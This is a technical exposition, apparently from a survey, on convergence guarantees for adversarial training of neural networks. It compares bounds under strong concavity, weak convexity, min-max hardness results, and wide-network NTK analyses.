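μ‖x̂ − x*‖² ≤ ⟨∇ₓℓ(θ, x*), x̂ − x*⟩ + ⟨∇ₓℓ(θ, x̂), x* − x̂⟩.

The first inner product is at most zero because x* is the maximiser. The second is at most δ because δ is the largest value it can take over the perturbation set. Therefore x̂ lies within √(δ/μ) of x*, and the gradient used in training differs from the correct one by at most L_θx √(δ/μ).

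### The descent inequality and the step size

Smoothness limits how much Φ can rise above its linear approximation during a step. Provided η ≤ 1/L, Wang and colleagues obtain

E[Φ(θ_{t+1})] ≤ Φ(θ_t) − (η/2)‖∇Φ(θ_t)‖² + η L_θx² δ/μ + Lη²σ²,

where the expectation is over the random choice of batch. The negative term is the progress that gradient descent makes. The δ term is the harm the attack's error can do, and the σ² term is the harm from batch noise. This inequality allows Φ to rise on some steps, as long as the total progress outweighs the total harm.

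Let Δ be the excess loss at the start, Φ(θ_0) − min Φ. Over the whole run Φ cannot fall by more than Δ, so adding up T steps and dividing by Tη/2 bounds the average squared gradient norm by

2Δ/(Tη) + 2Lησ² + 2L_θx² δ/μ.

A small η makes 2Δ/(Tη) large because training barely moves, and a large η amplifies the batch noise. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

η = √(Δ/(TLσ²)).

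Each then equals 2σ√(LΔ/T), and the theorem follows:

(1/T) Σ_t E‖∇Φ(θ_t)‖² ≤ 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2L_θx² δ/μ.

The proof also needs η ≤ 1/L, which for this choice of η means T ≥ ΔL/σ². This is the corrected version of the proof. Wang and colleagues credit Jiaojiao Fan with finding a bug in the original.

Using this step size requires knowing Δ, L and σ before training, and nobody knows them for a real network. The theorem bounds an average over steps, so it guarantees that some step has a small expected gradient but not that the last one does. It also doesn't show that a stationary point has a low robust loss. Wang and colleagues therefore go further than the theorem when they conclude that their algorithm can find a robust final model θ_T if δ is small enough.

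### A numerical example

Suppose L_θθ, L_θx and L_xθ are all 1, μ = 0.1, δ = 0.01, and Δ = σ = 1. Then L = 1/0.1 + 1 = 11, and the attack's point lies within √0.1 ≈ 0.32 of the maximiser. The floor is 2 · 0.01/0.1 = 0.2. The other term also falls to 0.2 after T = 4,400 steps with η = 1/220, which is well below the limit of 1/11.

The average squared gradient norm is then at most 0.4, far below 2LΔ = 22, the largest value possible for a smooth function with excess loss Δ. Quadrupling the number of steps to 17,600, with η reduced to match, lowers the bound only from 0.4 to 0.3, and no number of steps lowers it below 0.2.

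The bound is sensitive to μ, which affects both terms:

| μ | δ | L | Floor | Steps until the other term is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 11 | 0.2 | 4,400 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 11 | 0.02 | 4,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 101 | 2 | 40,400 |

### Why more steps do not remove the floor

Small steps average out batch noise because its direction varies from step to step, but the attack's error can point the same way at every step, in which case averaging doesn't reduce it.

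A one-dimensional example shows that training can get stuck. Let the loss be θx − (μ/2)x² with x in [−r, r], and set θ = μr. The loss is strongly concave in x and peaks at x = r, so the gradient of the robust loss with respect to θ is r. Suppose the attack returns x = 0. The slope in x there is θ, and the interval extends r beyond that point, so the first-order gap is δ = rθ = μr². The parameter gradient at x = 0 is zero, so training never changes θ, even though the squared gradient of the robust loss is r² = δ/μ.

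With μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the squared gradient stays at 0.1 forever, half the theorem's floor of 0.2. The factor of two arises because Wang and colleagues simplify the proof by replacing 1 + Lη with its upper limit of 2. Without that simplification, the floor for small η is close to L_θx² δ/μ, which this example attains exactly. So a better proof can't remove the floor without assuming more about the attack.

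If the gap varies, the same argument works with the average of δ over examples and steps in place of the largest value. This matters for the algorithm that Wang and colleagues analyse, because it deliberately starts with a weak attack, a choice based on their experiments. The algorithm stops perturbing an input once the first-order gap falls below a target, and on CIFAR-10 they lower that target linearly from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 of 120 epochs. The average target is about 0.21, so the floor would be less than half of what δ = 0.5 gives. But the attack also stops after ten PGD steps, whether or not it has reached the target, so the algorithm doesn't guarantee the δ that the theorem assumes.

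### Assuming closeness directly

One can also bound the gradient error without using the first-order gap. *Amata* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method that begins with a few large PGD steps per input and gradually shifts to more and smaller ones. Its convergence theorem assumes that the attack's point always lies within some distance d of the maximiser. The gradient error is then at most L_θx d, and the convergence bound is the same as Wang and colleagues' except that the floor is 5L_θx² d². Putting L_θx d into Wang and colleagues' descent inequality would reduce the 5 to 2.

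Ye and colleagues describe this distance in the main text as the distance from the adversarial example to the original input, but in the appendix they define it as the distance to the maximiser, and the proof uses that definition. Under the main text's wording, an attack that left every input unchanged would have distance zero, and the theorem would wrongly imply that ordinary training converges to a stationary point of the robust loss.

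The new floor does not contain μ, which seems to help when the peak is flat, but Ye and colleagues still assume strong concavity to show that Φ is smooth. Unlike a first-order gap, the distance to the maximiser cannot be measured without finding the maximiser.

### Is the loss ever strongly concave?

For a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss, the inner problem is not strongly concave on any ball. Strong concavity requires the loss at the midpoint of a segment to exceed the average of the losses at its ends by at least μ/8 times the squared length, for some positive μ. But cross-entropy is convex in the input x within each region where no unit switches on or off. There are finitely many such regions, so every ball, however small, contains a smaller ball inside one of them. For any segment in that smaller ball, the loss at the midpoint is at most the average of the losses at the ends, so no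 positive μ satisfies the requirement.

Shrinking r does not fix this. Wang and colleagues remark that the inner problem becomes more concave and easier to solve in a smaller ball. It plausibly does become easier, since a smaller ball usually contains fewer regions and the loss on it is closer to linear. But the proof uses strong concavity, and a linear function is not strongly concave.

Replacing ReLU units with smooth ones removes the sharp corners but leaves another difficulty, which concerns how well the network fits the data. Let D be the number of input coordinates, and take two opposite corners of the l-infinity ball around x_i. Each lies at squared distance Dr² from the centre. If we apply the strong concavity inequality from the centre to both corners and average, the gradient terms cancel. Cross-entropy is never negative, so

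ℓ(θ, x_i) ≥ μDr²/2.

Strong concavity thus keeps the loss on every unperturbed training example above a fixed level. For MNIST (D = 784) with r = 0.3, the right-hand side is about 35μ. Setting μ = 0.1, as in the numerical example, would require a loss of at least 3.5 on every clean training image, which is worse than guessing uniformly among ten digits (a loss of 2.3). If the network's loss on even one clean image is 0.01, μ is at most 0.00028, and the floor is above 70 when L_θx = 1 and δ = 0.01.

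The conflict is milder on CIFAR-10, where r = 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 and Dr² is about 3, so μ can be as large as two-thirds of the smallest clean loss. But as the network learns to fit its training data, the largest possible μ goes to zero and the floor grows without limit unless δ shrinks too. I think this is a more serious problem for the assumption than the kinks, since changing the activation function can remove them.

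### What a zero gap certifies without concavity

Without strong concavity, the first-order gap can be zero even where the loss is well below its maximum. For example, the loss x² + 0.2x on [−1, 1] has a maximum of 1.2, at x = 1. At x = −1 the loss is 0.8, but the gap is zero because the slope is −1.8, so the loss could increase only by moving outside the interval. The gap is also zero at x = −0.1, where the slope 2x + 0.2 is zero, even though the loss there is −0.01, the lowest in the interval.

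An attack is unlikely to stop at the minimum, but it can easily stop at x = −1. Gradient ascent with small steps ends there from any starting point left of −0.1, and these points make up 45% of the interval.

Adding a parameter θ to the loss shows how this affects training. Let the loss be x² + (0.2 + θ)x and start at θ = 0. The robust loss is 1 + |0.2 + θ|, so training should lower θ. But the parameter gradient at x = −1 is −1, so a descent step there raises θ. If the attack starts each search from its previous answer, it stays at x = −1 with a first-order gap δ of zero until θ reaches 1.8. Over that stretch, the loss at the attacked input falls from 0.8 to −1, while the robust loss rises from 1.2 to 3. A theorem whose error floor is proportional to δ would wrongly give a floor of zero here if one applied it without checking concavity.

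### Creating the peak with a penalty

Sinha and colleagues get strong concavity by giving up the fixed perturbation set. They let the attack move as far as it likes but charge it for distance. With half the squared Euclidean distance as the cost, the inner problem becomes

max_x [ ℓ(θ, x) − (λ/2)‖x − x_i‖² ],

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Let L_xx bound how fast the input gradient changes as x changes. The loss can bend upward with curvature at most L_xx, and the penalty adds downward curvature λ. If λ is greater than L_xx, the penalised loss is therefore strongly concave with μ = λ − L_xx, whatever the shape of the original loss.

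Write F(θ) for the average of these penalised maxima, and suppose the attack's penalised loss is always within ε of the maximum. With Δ now the initial excess of F over its minimum and σ² the variance of its single-example gradients, their theorem states that

(1/T) Σ_t E‖∇F(θ_t)‖² ≤ σ√(8L_F Δ/T) + 2L_θx² ε/(λ − L_xx),

where L_F = L_θθ + L_θx L_xθ/(λ − L_xx) and the step size is √(2Δ/(L_F σ²T)). The structure is the same as in Wang and colleagues' theorem, but ε is a value gap instead of a first-order gap. Their appendix contains an algebra slip in the descent inequality (a coefficient of 1 + L_F η/2 where expanding the square gives 1 − L_F η), which affects only the constants.

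Because the penalised problem is strongly concave, gradient ascent reduces the attack's error by a constant factor per iteration, so making ε tiny takes only a few more iterations.

This works only if the activation function is smooth. The input gradient jumps at a ReLU kink, so no finite L_xx exists and no λ is large enough. Sinha and colleagues recommend sigmoids or exponential linear units (ELUs), which resemble ReLUs but have a continuous slope. Building on work by Katz and colleagues, they also show that finding the worst input in a box is NP-hard for some ReLU networks, which means no known algorithm solves every such problem in reasonable time.

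This work doesn't provide a way to verify Wang and colleagues' concavity assumption, although they cite it for that purpose. The penalty makes the penalised loss concave but doesn't change ℓ. In the earlier example of x² + 0.2x, centred at x_i = 0, any λ above 2 gives the penalised loss a single peak. With λ = 4 the penalised loss is −x² + 0.2x, which peaks at x = 0.1, far from the true maximiser of ℓ at x = 1.

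The penalised problem still says something useful about the original one. Within a Euclidean ball of radius r the penalty is at most λr²/2, so for perturbation sets of that form

Φ(θ) ≤ F(θ) + λr²/2.

This is an upper bound on the robust loss. In the example with r = 1, λ = 4 gives a bound of 0.01 + 2 = 2.01, compared with a true maximum of 1.2. Lowering λ to 2.2 moves the peak to x = 1 and gives a bound of 0.1 + 1.1 = 1.2, which equals the true maximum. The best λ depends on r and the network, and for a large r it may lie below L_xx, where the guarantee no longer applies.

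On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained a convolutional network with ELUs and penalised the attack by about 0.37 times the squared distance. The penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. When they halved the penalty weight to allow larger perturbations, the loss was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the data. They acknowledge that for large perturbations their method becomes a heuristic, like other methods.

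The usual l-infinity balls are much too large for this certificate. A corner of the ball with r = 0.3 lies at squared distance 70.6 from its centre, so at a weight of 0.37 the penalty term alone adds 26 to the bound on the loss. Penalizing the squared l-infinity distance instead would match the ball better, but that distance depends only on the coordinate that moved furthest, so small changes to the other coordinates do not change the penalty. The penalty therefore adds no downward curvature in those directions, and the convergence theorem does not apply.

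## What can be proved when the inner problem has many peaks?

The proofs that assume strong concavity use it to show that the robust loss is smooth and that a small first-order gap implies a small gradient error. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) proves convergence without strong concavity. Its theorem allows any number of peaks in the inner problem and any number of kinks in the robust loss, but it requires a loss that is smooth in the parameters and an attack with a small value gap γ.

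### Weak convexity

Suppose that for each input x the loss is smooth in θ with constant L. Then the loss never falls below its linear approximation by more than a parabola:

ℓ(θ′, x) ≥ ℓ(θ, x) + ⟨∇_θ ℓ(θ, x), θ′ − θ⟩ − (L/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

This is equivalent to ℓ(θ, x) + (L/2)‖θ‖² being convex in θ. The maximum of any family of convex functions, finite or infinite, is convex. So the worst-case loss φ on one example becomes convex once we add (L/2)‖θ‖², and so does the average Φ over examples, which means Φ is weakly convex with constant L. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the loss in x, because x only labels the functions in the family.

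A weakly convex function can have V-shaped kinks, like the one in |θ|, but not upside-down ones, like the one in −|θ|, because adding a quadratic cannot make those convex. Taking a maximum of smooth functions creates only V-shaped kinks.

Now let x̂ be a point with value gap γ, and let g = ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x̂). The point x̂ stays in the perturbation set when θ changes, so the worst-case loss at θ′ is at least ℓ(θ′, x̂). Combining this with the inequality above gives

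φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) − γ + ⟨g, θ′ − θ⟩ − (L/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

When γ = 0, this is the inequality that every subgradient of a weakly convex function satisfies. When γ > 0, g is a subgradient with error γ. Averaging over examples gives the same inequality for Φ, with g the average gradient and γ the average value gap, Φ − Φ_A.

The vector g can still point the wrong way. For the loss bx on [−1, 1] with b = 0.001, the input x = −1 has a value gap of only 0.002, but it gives a gradient of −1 instead of the correct 1. The inequality still holds because b is so close to the kink that one small step using the wrong gradient raises the worst-case loss only slightly.

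### The Moreau envelope

A convergence proof needs some quantity that shrinks as training goes on. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions*, point out that for functions with kinks, neither of the two obvious candidates, the excess loss and the length of the shortest subgradient, has to approach zero during a run. For example, the gradient of |b| has length 1 at both b = 0.001 and b = 1,000, so its length doesn't show that the first point is nearly optimal.

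They use the Moreau envelope instead, a smoothed copy of the function. For Φ, with a convenient amount of smoothing, it is

Φ̃(θ) = min over θ′ of [ Φ(θ′) + L‖θ′ − θ‖² ].

Weak convexity lets Φ bend downward with curvature at most L, and the penalty adds upward curvature 2L. The bracket is therefore strongly convex in θ′ and has exactly one minimiser, which we call u. The envelope has a gradient everywhere, even where Φ has a kink:

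∇Φ̃(θ) = 2L(θ − u).

If this gradient is small, θ is close to u, since the distance between them is ‖∇Φ̃(θ)‖/(2L). The point u is also nearly stationary. Because u minimizes the bracket, zero is a subgradient of the bracket at u, so 2L(θ − u), which has the same norm as ∇Φ̃(θ), is a subgradient of Φ there. The robust loss at u is no higher than at θ. But θ itself may not be nearly stationary, since it may lie on the steep side of a kink in Φ.

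For |b| the envelope is Lb² when |b| is at most 1/(2L), and |b| − 1/(4L) beyond that. With L = 1, its gradient at b = 0.001 is 0.002, which reflects how close b is to the minimum much better than the slope of |b|, which is 1. The cycle between b = η/2 and b = −η/2 never lowers |b|, but the envelope's gradient at both points has length Lη, so they count as nearly stationary when the step is small. In the earlier example a + 2bx, the first step raises Φ by 3η but lowers the envelope by η − 4Lη².

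Training never computes the envelope or the point u. They appear only in the proof.

### The bound with an approximate maximiser

Assume that every parameter gradient has length at most G. Let u_t be the minimiser that belongs to θ_t, and let the outer step be θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηg_t. Since the envelope at θ_{t+1} is a minimum, plugging in u_t can only overestimate it:

Φ̃(θ_{t+1}) ≤ Φ(u_t) + L‖θ_t − ηg_t − u_t‖² ≤ Φ̃(θ_t) + 2Lη⟨g_t, u_t − θ_t⟩ + LG²η².

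The inner product is negative when the step moves towards u_t. By the subgradient inequality with error γ, it is at most

Φ(u_t) − Φ(θ_t) + γ + (L/2)‖u_t − θ_t‖².

Strong convexity of the bracket gives Φ(u_t) − Φ(θ_t) ≤ −(3L/2)‖u_t − θ_t‖². The inner product is therefore at most γ − L‖u_t − θ_t‖², which equals γ − ‖∇Φ̃(θ_t)‖²/(4L). Substituting this yields the descent inequality:

Φ̃(θ_{t+1}) ≤ Φ̃(θ_t) − (η/2)‖∇Φ̃(θ_t)‖² + 2Lηγ + LG²η².

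From here the argument is the one for smooth functions. Let Δ = Φ(θ_0) − min Φ. Adding up T steps bounds the average squared envelope gradient by 2Δ/(Tη) + 2LG²η + 4Lγ. The first two terms are equal when η = √(Δ/(LG²T)), and the theorem follows:

(1/T) Σ_t ‖∇Φ̃(θ_t)‖² ≤ 4G√(LΔ/T) + 4Lγ.

With random batches, the same bound holds in expectation if the mean squared length of the batch gradient is at most G². If γ varies from step to step, its average replaces γ in the bound.

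Jin and colleagues state the result for any step size c/√(T + 1). Setting c = √(Δ/(LG²)) gives the same bound as here, except that they count T + 1 steps. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove the case γ = 0 with the same constant, 4. Jin and colleagues assume that the loss is smooth in θ and x jointly, but the proof uses only smoothness in θ.

Even a network with smooth activations rarely has finite G and L over all parameters, because the gradient for one layer's weights grows with the weights of the next. The theorem then covers only runs in which the weights stay bounded. Projecting the weights back onto a fixed ball whenever they leave it ensures this. Davis and Drusvyatskiy's proof includes that projection, which never increases the distance to u_t, and the same reasoning works when γ is positive.

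### The floor cannot be lower

Consider a single parameter θ and a perturbation set with just two inputs, x = 0 and x = 1. Near θ = 0, let the losses be

ℓ(θ, 0) = −0.01 − θ²/2 and ℓ(θ, 1) = −0.1θ − θ²/2.

(Adding a constant makes them positive, and for large |θ| they can level off so that Φ has a minimum.) Both are smooth with L = 1. At θ = 0 the worst input is x = 1, where the loss is 0.01 higher than at x = 0, and raising θ would lower the robust loss. But if the attack returns x = 0, the parameter gradient is zero and training never leaves θ = 0.

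The point u is 0.1, so the envelope gradient is −0.2 and its square is 0.04, which is exactly 4Lγ. No proof can lower the floor unless it assumes more than a bound on the value gap.

### Compared with strong concavity

| | Strongly concave in x | Any shape in x |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the attack | first-order gap δ | value gap γ |
| Quantity that shrinks | ‖∇Φ‖² | ‖∇Φ̃‖² |
| Term that shrinks with T | 4σ√(LΔ/T) | 4G√(LΔ/T) |
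| Floor | 2L_θx² δ/μ | 4Lγ |
| Meaning of L | L_θx L_xθ/μ + L_θθ | L_θθ |

The right-hand column contains no μ and doesn't depend on how far x̂ is from a maximiser. It therefore suits the local maxima that Mądry and colleagues saw, which were far apart but had nearly equal losses. The value gap also detects the failure that the first-order gap did not detect in the previous section, since γ grew from 0.4 to 4 while the attack stayed at x = −1 with δ = 0.

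One drawback is that G replaces σ. With exact full-batch gradients, σ is zero but G is not, because gradients on either side of a kink differ even without noise.

The other drawback is the weaker measure of progress. In the earlier example, L_θθ = 1, μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Strong concavity implies γ ≤ δ, so the new floor is 0.04, compared with the old floor of 0.2, but it applies to the squared gradient of the envelope rather than of Φ. Φ is smooth with constant 11 in that example, so its gradient at θ can be up to 1 + 11/2 = 6.5 times as long as the envelope gradient. The new floor therefore becomes 6.5² × 0.04, or about 1.7, when converted to the squared gradient of Φ. Where strong concavity holds, the older theorem can thus give a tighter bound on the gradient at θ itself. Jin and colleagues' theorem is valuable because it applies where strong concavity fails, which for ReLU networks with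 cross-entropy is everywhere.

### What real attacks and networks do not supply

Bounding γ requires an upper bound on the maximum, which some verifiers provide but PGD restarts do not, however many are run. The losses in Mądry and colleagues' restarts clustered tightly, which makes a small γ plausible for those networks, but Tjeng and colleagues used exact search to find adversarial examples that a strong attack had missed.

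Computing the maximum exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so a proof can't assume a fast attack with γ = 0 on every ReLU network. The hardness result is about the worst networks, and by itself it doesn't rule out small value gaps on the networks that training produces.

I would worry more about smoothness in θ, because ReLU units break it in a way that also breaks weak convexity. Suppose a network with two labels scores the correct one max(0, wx) and the other 0, with x between 0.9 and 1.1. When w is below zero, the loss is log 2 for every x. When w is above zero, the worst input is x = 0.9 and the loss falls as w grows. The slope of the robust loss therefore drops from 0 to −0.45 at w = 0. Adding a multiple of w² cannot remove this drop, so it cannot make the function convex. The argument above fails for this network for every L, even if the attack is perfect.

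Smooth activation functions avoid the problem.

### Without smoothness

Some theory covers ReLU networks by replacing smoothness with a condition on how complicated a function's graph can be. A function is semialgebraic if finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph. A ReLU network's scores are semialgebraic. Cross-entropy is not, because it involves exponentials and logarithms, but it belongs to a wider class, often called tame, whose functions cannot oscillate infinitely many times in a bounded region. Taking the maximum over an l-infinity ball keeps a function in this class, so Φ is also tame.

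Bolte, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact subgradient methods for semialgebraic functions*, study descent with subgradients that contain a persistent error of size ε. They assume that the iterates stay bounded, allow a fixed step size, and prove that the iterates eventually fluctuate near the critical points, at a distance proportional to ε^ρ, where the exponent ρ depends on the geometry of the function. Their results extend to tame functions.

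This conclusion is weaker than the envelope bound. The exponent is unknown for a real network, and "critical" is a loose standard for functions with concave kinks. The usual definition counts the peak of −|θ| as critical, even though the function decreases in every direction from it.

The two results also measure error differently. The theorem of Bolte and colleagues requires the gradient to be close to a true subgradient, and a small value gap doesn't ensure that. In the example of bx at b = 0.001, the value gap was 0.002 but the gradient was off by 2. Applying their theorem to adversarial training would require either an attack that finds a point near a maximiser or a new argument that, even without weak convexity, near-ties do no harm, and neither is available for PGD.

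### How hard is the joint problem?

A weaker goal, which might avoid the need to find the inner maximum, is to find a local min-max point. This is a pair (θ, x) at which no small change to θ lowers the loss much and no small change to x raises it much. To first order, x must have a first-order gap of at most ε, and θ must meet the corresponding condition for lowering the loss. Even then, x can be far from the worst-case input.

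*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that even finding approximate local min-max points of smooth functions with bounded slope is PPAD-complete. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but no polynomial-time algorithm for finding one is known. The best-known example is computing a Nash equilibrium. The result applies to convex, compact domains and to moves short enough that smoothness guarantees a solution.

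This theorem does not cover adversarial training, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. Its hardness proof uses coupled constraints, in which the allowed x depends on θ, whereas in adversarial training the perturbation set is the same for every θ. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) reports that the 2020 result already holds when the objective is concave in x, and that the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear objective if the two players face different constraints. But with separate constraints, algorithms solve the concave case at polynomial rates. Coupling also breaks the derivation of weak convexity, which relied on x̂ staying in the set after θ changed.

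Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) close this gap in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* by proving PPAD-hardness when θ and x each range over their own hypercube, as in adversarial training with bounded weights and inputs restricted to an l-infinity ball. So no algorithm can find ε-approximate solutions in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the problem, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

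Earlier proofs encoded a hard problem in the gradients of the objective, but the gradients also contained a stray term proportional to the difference between the two players' variables. A constraint coupling those variables kept the difference small. Bernasconi and Castiglioni drop the constraint, make many copies of each variable, and give each copy a quadratic term with a different coefficient. On some copies the coefficient nearly cancels the stray term, whatever its size. A further construction ensures that any unwanted solution would itself solve a PPAD-hard problem.

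In ordinary minimisation, by contrast, gradient descent finds approximate stationary points efficiently because the loss is a potential that keeps falling. Simultaneous descent and ascent has no such potential, which is consistent with the cycling often seen in practice.

The new theorem concerns arbitrary smooth functions, including ones built to be hard, rather than the losses of trained networks. It doesn't conflict with the value-gap theorem, because that theorem guarantees near-stationary points of Φ in polynomially many steps only by assuming that something else has nearly solved the inner problem.

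### Minimising the loss against a fixed attack

*Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* (Fiez, Jin and colleagues, 2021) takes the attack as given and minimises Φ_A instead of Φ. The attacker has k algorithms, which may be randomised, and uses whichever finds the highest loss. Restarting one algorithm from several random points is a special case.

Since A(θ) changes with θ, the gradient of the loss against a single attack has two parts:

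∇_θ ℓ(θ, A(θ)) + DA(θ) · ∇ₓ ℓ(θ, A(θ)),

where DA(θ) contains the derivatives of the attack's output with respect to the parameters. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first part. Danskin's theorem justifies leaving out the second when A(θ) is the unique maximiser, but it gives no such permission for an imperfect attack. Fiez and colleagues therefore differentiate through every step of the attack.

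For their theorem, the loss must be bounded by some B, and its gradient, taken in θ and x together, must have length at most G and be smooth with constant L. The attack must be smooth as well. For a fixed random seed, its output may move at most G_A times as far as θ does, and DA may change at most L_A times as fast as θ. The loss against each algorithm is then smooth in θ with constant

L̂ = L(1 + G_A)² + G L_A,

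and the maximum over the k algorithms is weakly convex. From there the envelope argument applies with γ = 0, because the training objective is now the loss at the point that the attack really returns. Stochastic gradient descent brings the expected squared envelope gradient of Φ_A below ε² within a number of steps of order B L̂ G²(1 + G_A)²/ε⁴.

If the attacks involve no randomness, a proximal method is faster. At each step it approximately minimises the loss against the attack plus a penalty for moving away from the current point. It needs about ε⁻³ gradient computations per algorithm, or about ε⁻² times a polynomial in k, depending on how one solves this minimisation problem.

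The constants can be enormous. For K steps of gradient ascent with step size α, the proof gives G_A = (1 + αL)^K, because each step can increase the distance between two nearby runs of the attack by a factor of up to 1 + αL. The runs can separate where the loss curves upward in x, for instance when they start on either side of the bottom of a valley and climb away from each other. With αL = 1 and K = 10, G_A is 1,024, and the guaranteed number of training steps grows by a factor of roughly (1 + G_A)⁴, or about a trillion. If the loss is concave in x, G_A grows only linearly in K, and if it is strongly concave, G_A doesn't depend on K at all. Many peaks therefore still weaken the guarantee, but by increasing the number of training steps rather than by imposing a floor.

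The theorem also does not cover the standard attack, because projected ascent is not smooth in the required sense. The derivative of the projection onto the perturbation set jumps at the boundary. Mądry and colleagues' version of PGD also uses the sign function, which is itself discontinuous.

A more basic concern is that differentiating through the attack lets training lower Φ_A by making the attack fail. Let θ lie in [0, 1] and x in [−1, 1], with loss

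θx + 2(1 − θ)x².

The robust loss is 2 − θ, so θ = 1 is best. Suppose the attack takes one ascent step of size 1 from x = 0. The slope there is θ, so the attack returns x = θ. At θ = 0.9 the ordinary gradient is 0.9 − 2(0.81) = −0.72, and a descent step raises θ toward its best value. But differentiating through the attack lowers θ, because the loss at the point the attack returns is Φ_A(θ) = 3θ² − 2θ³, which has gradient 0.54 at θ = 0.9. If training continues this way, θ approaches 0. At θ = 0 the loss is flat at the attack's starting point, so the attack does not move, and Φ_A is zero while the robust loss has risen to 2.

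Fiez and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 100 epochs against ten steps of gradient ascent, without projection so that the attack would fit the theory. Over five runs, the full gradient, which includes the extra term, gave better accuracy under attack than the ordinary one. This held for attacks with other step sizes and step counts, and for ascent with Adam, a common adaptive optimiser. Both gradients did better than training without an attack. The length of the full gradient also didn't grow exponentially with K at the points they checked, which suggests that the trillion-fold factor is far too pessimistic for this network. The experiment is small, though, and without projection the attacks weren't confined to a fixed perturbation set, so the results are hard to compare with the usual measurements of robustness.

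## Why does training a very wide network converge against any attack?

Every bound so far depends on the attack, through its first-order gap, its value gap or its smoothness. Gao and colleagues prove a bound in which the attack doesn't appear. The attack may be weak or discontinuous, as long as it returns points in the perturbation sets. However, the result requires an enormously wide network, and it bounds Φ_A instead of Φ.

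### Almost linear in the weights

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units:

f(θ, x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j σ(⟨w_j, x⟩)

Here σ is the activation function and each a_j is +1 or −1. Training changes only the weight vectors w_j, which start at random Gaussian values. Suppose that every input has length 1 and that the slope of σ changes at a rate of at most C. The gradient of the output with respect to w_j is (1/√m) a_j σ′(⟨w_j, x⟩) x. If training moves the weights a total distance R, the full gradient changes by at most CR/√m, so the output differs from its linear approximation at the start by at most

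CR²/(2√m).

The linear part doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The gradient has roughly the same length at every width, so moving the weights a distance R can still change the output by an amount of order R. With R = 10 and C = 1, the bound on the error is 5 for a hundred units and 0.05 for a million.

In the network with a million units, a typical weight vector has a starting length of about 28 for MNIST's 784-pixel images, and training moves it by about 0.01. No single unit changes noticeably, but the million small changes together produce a different classifier.

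Theorists describe this regime with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It is the inner product of the output gradients at two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇_θ f(θ, x), ∇_θ f(θ, x′)⟩

The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much training on input x′ affects the output at input x. To first order, a gradient step of size η on the loss at x′ changes the output at x by −η K(x, x′) times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at x′. In most networks K changes as the weights change, but in a very wide network it stays close to its initial value. That value hardly depends on the random initial weights, because it averages over many units. Training then behaves like fitting a linear model whose features are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at initialization.

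Convergence proofs need this because of what it does to the loss. Cross-entropy is convex as a function of the network's output, and a convex function of a linear function is convex. So at each fixed input x, the loss is almost convex in the weights:

ℓ(θ′, x) ≥ ℓ(θ, x) + ⟨∇_θ ℓ(θ, x), θ′ − θ⟩ − e,

where the error e shrinks as the width grows, provided θ and θ′ both stay near the start. The inequality says nothing about the shape of the loss in x, which may have any number of peaks.

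### The theorem for deep ReLU networks

Gao and colleagues' first theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks with a single output. A fixed random matrix maps the d input coordinates to m units. The network then applies H trainable m × m weight matrices, each followed by a ReLU, and a fixed random vector combines the last layer into the output. The loss must be a convex, smooth function of the output that changes at a bounded rate. Cross-entropy with two labels meets these conditions.

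The theorem compares training with the best robust network in a small ball around the random start. The ball contains all networks whose H trainable matrices each lie within R/√m of their starting values, measured by the square root of the summed squared differences. So R sets how far the weights may move. Write θ* for the network in the ball with the smallest robust loss Φ. The conditions are:

- The training inputs and their perturbation sets lie on the unit sphere.
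- R is at least of order 1, and the width m is at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ and at least of order d².
- Each outer step has size η of order τ/(mH²) and uses the gradient over all n examples.
- After each step, the algorithm projects the weights back onto the ball.
- Training runs for T steps, with T of order R²H²/τ².

Then, with high probability over the random start,

min_t Φ_A(θ_t) ≤ Φ(θ*) + τ.

Therefore, at some step, the loss against the attack is within τ of the smallest robust loss in the ball. Whether that smallest loss is itself low depends on which networks lie near the initial network.

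The restriction to the unit sphere still allows image data, because one can scale images down and append a coordinate that brings the length of each to exactly 1. Any perturbation set then has a counterpart on the sphere, although the appended coordinate has to change whenever the pixels do.

### The proof

The proof follows the distance from the current weights θ_t to θ*. Let g_t be the average parameter gradient at the attacked inputs x̂_i. Projecting onto the ball cannot increase the distance to θ*, since θ* is in the ball and the ball is convex. Expanding the square gives

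‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ*‖² − 2η⟨g_t, θ_t − θ*⟩ + η²‖g_t‖².

If the inner product is large enough, the step brings the weights closer to θ*. Near-convexity at each attacked input, averaged over the examples, bounds it from below:

⟨g_t, θ_t − θ*⟩ ≥ Φ_A(θ_t) − (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ*, x̂_i) − e.

The sum is the loss of the best robust network at inputs that the attack chose against a different network, θ_t. Nothing is known about these inputs except that each x̂_i lies in X_i, but that is enough:

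ℓ(θ*, x̂_i) ≤ max_{x ∈ X_i} ℓ(θ*, x).

No attack on θ_t can produce an input on which θ* does worse than its own worst case. Averaged over the examples, the right-hand side is Φ(θ*). If G bounds the length of g_t, then

‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ*‖² − 2η(Φ_A(θ_t) − Φ(θ*)) + 2ηe + η²G².

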